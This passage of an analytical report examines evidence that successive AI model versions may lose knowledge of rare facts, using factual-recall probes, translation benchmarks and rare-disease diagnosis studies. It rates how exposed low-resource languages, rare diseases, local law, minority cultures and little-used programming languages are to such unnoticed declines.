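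Greater caution probably doesn't explain that fall. Declining a question raises the index if the model would have answered wrongly and lowers it if the model would have answered correctly. A model that declines the questions it is least sure of should lose fewer right answers than wrong ones, so its index should rise. GPT-5.2 therefore probably knew fewer of the answers or guessed more often, and the index can't show which.

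In an informal test of recall of obscure facts in January 2026, GPT-5.2 was about half as accurate as GPT-5.1. Critics replied that OpenAI would have noticed such a large regression, and that the new model had more likely learned to decline to answer when unsure. The experimenter then counted how often each model attempted an answer and found that the rate had dropped too little to explain the fall in accuracy.

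A made-up example shows why that count matters. Suppose GPT-5.1 attempts 100 questions and gets 40 right. If GPT-5.2 knows just as much but declines questions at random, it would have to decline about 50 for its correct answers to fall to 20. If it mainly declines questions it would get wrong, it would have to decline even more. So if correct answers fall by half while attempts drop only slightly, that suggests caution isn't the only cause.

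A later version of the test covered the deaths of lesser-known people and plotted accuracy by date. GPT-5.2 did especially badly on deaths between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI gives August 2025 as the end of its training data. It might have learned of these deaths but failed to recall them because it answered as if it were still mid-2024, when the people were alive. But GPT-5.2 was also worse than other models on deaths in 2022 and 2023, which this doesn't explain.

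Li found almost no difference between GPT-5.1, which scored 68.7%, and GPT-5.2, which scored about 68.0%. The score fell more between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Many of Li's questions are about long-established facts, such as the founding years of universities. If GPT-5.2 did lose knowledge, the loss probably affected recent and thinly reported events more than older facts.

OpenAI's published check for factual errors would probably have missed such a loss. In its safety report on GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, using a grading model with web access. This is a sensible way to estimate how often users get false information, but few users ask about rare facts, such as when an obscure person died.

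### What outsiders cannot establish

An outsider trying to explain a fall would first need to know whether the new version was built from the old one. Li tried to infer this from shared mistakes. When two independently trained models both get a question about a rare fact wrong, they almost never give the same wrong answer, while versions that share parameters do so on 30% or more of these questions.

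Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer on 89% of the questions that both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update. The figure was below 10% for each pair of successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Li takes this as a sign of separate training runs, but says a heavily modified base model could give the same result. Other observers think, based on prices and on accuracy about recent events, that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base and that GPT-5.2 has a new one.

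Li's samples are also small. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never gave the same wrong answer, but there were only 15 questions that both got wrong. Even if the true match rate were 10%, there would be a 21% chance of finding no matches among 15.

Training data is just as hard to reconstruct. Willison (2025) notes in *GPT-5.2* that the stated end of the training data moved from September 2024 for GPT-5.1 to August 2025 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI must have added newer text, but we can't tell from the date what older text it removed, how it weighted the rest, or whether it trained the model from scratch.

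Compression is another possible cause, but users can rarely check for it. After OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, Ted Sanders, a research manager there, wrote that the company had not quantized the model and that its parameters were the same. He added that OpenAI gives any changed model a new name in its developer interface, except for one model that it openly updates (quoted in Willison, 2025). His statement is useful reassurance, but outsiders cannot verify it.

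Independent checks work better when the developer publishes the parameters. Li cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues, who compared Meta's published Llama models with the versions offered by 31 commercial services. Eleven of the services produced measurably different output. A closed model has no published original to compare against, and Li cites other work in which tests based only on a model's text detected quantization no better than chance.

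A single leaderboard score may include answers from more than one model. Artificial Analysis lists the September score for Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions instead of Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also has a fallback, so part of its 2-point gain over Fable 5 could come from a change in which model answered which questions.

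## Which domains are most at risk

Outsiders can rarely show what one update did to one subject, but they can judge which subjects are most exposed. Five features make a domain vulnerable:

- Little training text covers it.
- Its facts are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from other things it knows.
- No program can check the answers, so developers can't easily reward correct ones in training.
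- Headline benchmarks leave it out.
- Few experts in the subject use the model, so few people would notice a fall.

Models are more likely to lose knowledge in domains with little text or many arbitrary facts. People are more likely to notice the loss if benchmarks cover the domain or experts use the model for it. If answers can be checked automatically, developers have a way to repair the loss.

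The evidence is strongest for domains with little text. Kandpal and colleagues lowered a model's accuracy by deleting the relevant documents from its training data. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between how well models translate a language and the logarithm of its share of a large web crawl. Both results explain low accuracy better than they explain a drop between model versions. The closest evidence on such drops comes from Gu and colleagues, who prevented models from learning a subject by making its documents a smaller share of the training data, but their subject was invented people.

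Li's probes give direct evidence that models of a given size hardly improved at recalling obscure, arbitrary facts in almost three years. Scores on graduate-level science rose quickly over the same period.

The case for the other three features rests mostly on inference. Reasoning training often raised scores on mathematics questions and lowered them on culture questions, which is consistent with automatic checks helping, but the two subjects differ in many other ways. It is hard to establish whether developers let performance on some subjects decline because headline benchmarks omit them. Testing the effect of having few expert users would require records of who complained about what.

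### Low-resource languages

M-GATE is useful for tracking change over time. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language-services company RWS, had 53 models translate English sentences into another language and back again. Three language models from different providers then compared the resulting English with the original and judged how much of the meaning had survived, so the judging didn't require proficiency in the other language.

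Across the models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, average translation scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten languages least represented in training data, and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. High-resource scores had less room to rise, but low-resource translation clearly improved.

The trend comes from comparing different models, so a single update could still have made one language worse. In Tan and colleagues' figures, Qwen3.5-9B is slightly worse than Qwen3-8B at predicting non-English encyclopedia articles, which may be an example. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changes the names and numbers in school math problems, which lowered accuracy in Twi, a language of Ghana, by a median of 12.1 points for open models and 13.5 for closed ones. More encouragingly, Gemini 3.0 Flash withstood such changes better than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

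Users may lose more by switching developers than by accepting an update. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models on sequences of languages from different regions. GLM-5 had the highest score on the East Asian sequence, 90.4. On the low-resource African and South American sequences, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 75.4 and no other model exceeded 43.7. Someone who chose GLM-5 for its East Asian score would therefore have a model that scored more than 30 points below Gemini 3 Flash on the low-resource languages.

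Small tests make drops in scores hard to detect. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) used a benchmark with only 100 questions per language. Igbo scores moved by up to 16 points between consecutive checkpoints of one training run, while scores on German benchmarks moved by about 1 point. A real 10-point drop in Igbo could easily be mistaken for noise.

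The risk also depends on the task. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic about as well as in English. Translation was much harder, because the model has to write the language as well as understand it. A developer who tested only topic recognition could miss a decline in the model's writing, much as multiple-choice tests hid most of the damage that pruning did to a model's Swahili.

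Training on more text can repair much of the weakness. In *AfriqueLLM* (2026), further pretraining on African languages raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score by more than 25 points in 10 of 11 languages, with a gain of 37.1 points in Hausa. Languages outside the training mix benefited much less, so a developer who adds text in some small languages may do little for others.

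### Would synthetic data harm small languages first?

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that model collapse threatens low-resource communities most. Their main argument is that synthetic text can make up a larger share of the text in these communities' languages. How much people write and publish online depends heavily on their community's resources, but AI makes text easy to produce everywhere. For example, if AI adds 500,000 pages to a language with a million human-written pages and 3,000 pages to a language with a thousand, synthetic text makes up 33% of the first collection and 75% of the second.

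Communities with little money also have fewer ways to respond. In a simple theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues use as an example, cutting the error tenfold requires ten times as much real data, or a hundred times as much if a tenth of the data is synthetic. A community that can't afford to collect more real text may generate synthetic text to keep its language visible in training data, and so add to the problem.

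Automatic cleaning can do further harm by removing authentic but unusual language. One widely used web collection excludes every page that contained any of about 400 offensive words, including pages where minority groups had reclaimed some of those words.

The argument about shares is plausible, but the paper's experiment gives it little support. Jarvis and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 predicted text in several languages and then added generated sentences. They report that low-resource languages shifted most, but the worst affected languages they name are Swedish and Polish. Burkert and colleagues class Polish as high-resource. GPT-2 also learned mainly from English, so its difficulty with a language is a poor measure of how much text exists in it. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary.

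They also acknowledge reasons for doubt. People usually tell a model which language to write in, which limits its drift towards English. If every language had the same proportion of synthetic text, the largest languages might suffer first.

M-GATE provides evidence against rapid harm, because scores in small languages rose while AI-written text was spreading across the web. Better training has so far outweighed any damage to translation. The scores may not reflect damage to local idioms or knowledge, though, because every M-GATE translation starts from an English sentence. The benchmark also includes only languages with a settled written standard, which excludes Kurdish, for example, because it has two competing standards and two writing systems. Languages without a settled standard may be among the most exposed.

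### Rare diseases

Newer models score much higher than older ones on medical exam questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports scores of 95.0% to 99.5% for five recent models, compared with 68.2% for GPT-3.5 on similar material in an earlier study. Models do much worse at diagnosing very rare diseases. On the ultra-rare cases Jiang and colleagues tested, even DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning reached only 22.4%.

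The evidence on change over time is much weaker for these cases. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,213 published cases. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser, a conventional diagnostic program. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested the much newer GPT-5.4 on 873 cases from a later edition of the same collection. It scored 22.9% without outside sources.

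Accuracy was low in both studies, but they used different cases and marking rules, so comparing them can't show whether newer models have improved, stalled or declined. For example, Reese and colleagues accepted the name of a disease group in place of the exact genetic subtype.

The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies. AI systems got 52.0% of cases right on a benchmark where 29.3% of diseases were ultra-rare, but 21.7% on one where 52.8% were ultra-rare. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues rated all the results they combined as having a high risk of bias, mostly because the test cases could have appeared in the models' training data. A developer could report excellent results by testing on the better-known rare diseases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large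 Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, three models each diagnosed 36 of 40 cases correctly.

Knowing about a rare disease and recognising it in a patient are separate abilities. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) tested six older models on the genes and symptoms of 10,892 diseases. The two commercial models recalled more than 60% of the links between genes and diseases. Their symptom lists overlapped little with those compiled by experts; a median of less than 10% of all the listed symptoms appeared on both. Yet a conventional diagnostic program ranked diseases almost as well with the models' lists as with the expert ones. The models did much worse when asked for a diagnosis directly.

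Having a model answer only when it is confident offers limited protection. If a model is right in a share *p* of all cases and answers only a fraction *c* of them, its accuracy on those it answers can't exceed *p*/*c*. For example, if a small model diagnoses 4.6% of ultra-rare cases correctly and answers only the tenth it is most sure of, its accuracy would be 46% even if that tenth included every case it gets right. A confident mistake can lead to needless tests for the patient and misleading advice to relatives about what they might inherit.

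### Local law, minority cultures and regional history

Badhe and colleagues cite research showing that models do well on bar exams but often invent answers about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and rarely cited cases. This is evidence of low accuracy at one point in time, not of a decline. The closest sign of a decline is in Cacioli's comparison of Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, where reliable losses outnumbered gains in law. But that comparison used general exam questions, which are little guide to how well models know local law, such as a town's planning rules.

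Local law has nearly all the features of a vulnerable domain. Suppose one county gives tenants 20 days to appeal a decision and most others give 30. A model could not infer the exception from general principles of law, and "30 days" will appear far more often in its training data. The county can also change its deadline at any time.

For minority cultures, Badhe and colleagues cite CPopQA, which asks models to rank holidays by popularity. Models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on those of sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Other studies found that models confused the histories of distinct indigenous peoples. These results also measure accuracy without comparing versions of a model, so they don't show whether knowledge was lost. Harmon and colleagues did measure losses in "culture", but their questions were about sport and films rather than minority cultures.

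Regional history also suffers from gaps in the written record. Models learn mostly from modern web text, and some communities' archives reached the web late or only in part. Even when given the document, a model may lack the background to interpret it properly. Badhe and colleagues describe models that inserted archaic letters from the wrong period while correcting transcriptions of old manuscripts. A specialist would notice the mistake at once, but other readers might think the text was authentic.

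### Little-used programming languages and rare mathematics

Some programming languages are as scarce in training data as small human languages. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) counts 10,800 samples of Julia, a language for scientific computing, in a collection with 3.2 million samples of Python. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) reports 22,200 public code repositories in Racket and 18.7 million in Java.

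*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests the extreme case with 80 problems in five deliberately odd programming languages, which are between 340 and more than 60,000 times rarer than Python on the code-sharing site GitHub. Models solved all 80 problems in mainstream languages, but the best score in the odd ones was 11.2%. Models mostly made logic errors in the less rare of the five languages, while most of their errors in the rarest were programs that would not compile.

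These results date from March 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. They show low accuracy at only one point in time. Difficulty contributes to that low accuracy as well as rarity, because people also struggle to write in languages designed to be awkward. Older languages that are still useful may be harder to monitor. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) notes that many organisations still depend on COBOL but benchmarks underrepresent it, which limits reliable testing.

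Programming differs from law and history because a computer can run the code and check the result. Mathematics has the same advantage when a model writes its proofs in a formal language. Even in a branch of algebra that only a few dozen people study, a developer can state many problems, let the model attempt each one, and reward every proof that a checking program accepts. The model can also rederive a forgotten result from the definitions, which is impossible for a fact like a county's appeal deadline.

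Diagnosis falls in between. Doctors may eventually confirm which disease a patient had, but Nguyen, Gray and colleagues point out that a grader who checks only the final answer can't tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

Rare domains where answers can be checked are therefore probably safer than equally rare domains where they can't. This is an inference, and EsoLang-Bench shows its limits, since a checker helps only if developers use it in training. The model also needs to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows 16 attempts, the chance of any reward is 0.16%. Developers would first have to teach it the basics from examples.

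### Can a model look up what it has lost?

People often reply that models don't need to remember rare facts because they can search for them. In *retrieval*, a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Mallen and colleagues found in 2022 that this helped considerably with questions about little-known subjects. Retrieval can also work better than specialised training. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues describe a fine-tuned diagnostic model that scored 47.6% on diseases in its training set but 7.0% on others. A system with retrieval scored 13.8% on those other diseases.

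Nguyen, Gray and colleagues separated the effect of having sources from the effect of being able to use them. They gave GPT-5.4 increasing amounts of help with three sets of published cases. The "poorly indexed" diseases are ones they couldn't match to an entry in Orphanet, often because researchers had described them only recently.

| Help given to GPT-5.4 | LIRICAL, 370 cases | Poorly indexed diseases, 150 cases | Wider sample, 573 cases |
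|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's findings only | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| Improved instructions | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| Medical databases and literature search added | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| Expert procedure added | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

Sources helped much more on the two sets where the model did poorly on its own than on LIRICAL. On the poorly indexed diseases, the expert procedure added more than the sources did. The procedure instructs the model to search for recently described diseases when some findings remain unexplained, and to compare its leading candidate with rarer diseases that fit the details better. Without such guidance, a model may never look up a disease that it fails to generate as a candidate.

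Retrieval can also make up for a small model's missing knowledge. With the same procedure and tools, a Qwen model that uses only three billion parameters per token scored 57.2% on the full collection of 873 cases (the last two sets in the table plus 150 others), close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%. But it scored 18 points below GPT-5.4 on LIRICAL, and it sometimes repeated steps without reaching an answer.

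Tests on published cases probably overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the databases and the test cases can draw on the same medical papers. Jiang and colleagues' simple matching program diagnosed 25.6% of ultra-rare cases, but only 5.2% under their strictest control for this overlap. The gain was smaller in a study of 515 real patients whom ordinary medical care had failed to diagnose. The procedure and tools raised GPT-5.3's accuracy from 16.7% to 20.4%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.6 to 6.8 points. Because the study included only undiagnosed patients, its cases were harder, so overlap may not explain the whole difference from the published cases.

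Other rare domains have fewer sources to search. A council may keep its fee schedule on paper, and a community may pass on its history by word of mouth. If a search finds only one page, the model has nothing to check it against, and that page may be AI-written. The model also needs enough background to tell a current rule from a repealed one, or one people's history from a neighbouring people's.

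Writing a good procedure takes expertise too. Clinicians supervised 42 rounds of revision to produce the one for rare diseases. A small language or a local archive may have nobody with the time to do this. Retrieval is therefore a much weaker remedy for lost knowledge in subjects with few records and few experts than in well-documented diseases.

### How the five domains compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. Exposure means how likely a new version is to get worse, or fall behind, without anyone noticing.

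| Domain | Exposure | Quality of evidence | Cost of an unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | High for the smallest, though average scores are rising | Fair: trends across many models, few reliable tests of single updates | Moderate to high, especially in medical or legal translation |
| Rare diseases | High: little text, arbitrary links and no simple check | Good on low accuracy, poor on change between versions | Very high for the patient and sometimes for relatives |
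| Local law and administration | High: rules vary by place and change often | Weak: mainly a survey of earlier studies | High: a missed deadline, a lost benefit or a fine |
| Minority cultures and regional history | Very high: all five features apply | Weak: low accuracy at one time | Hard to measure, because errors can enter later texts uncorrected |
| Little-used programming languages | Moderate: text is scarce, but a computer can test the code | Good on low accuracy in extreme cases, poor on change between versions | Usually low if the program fails visibly, high if it runs and gives wrong results |
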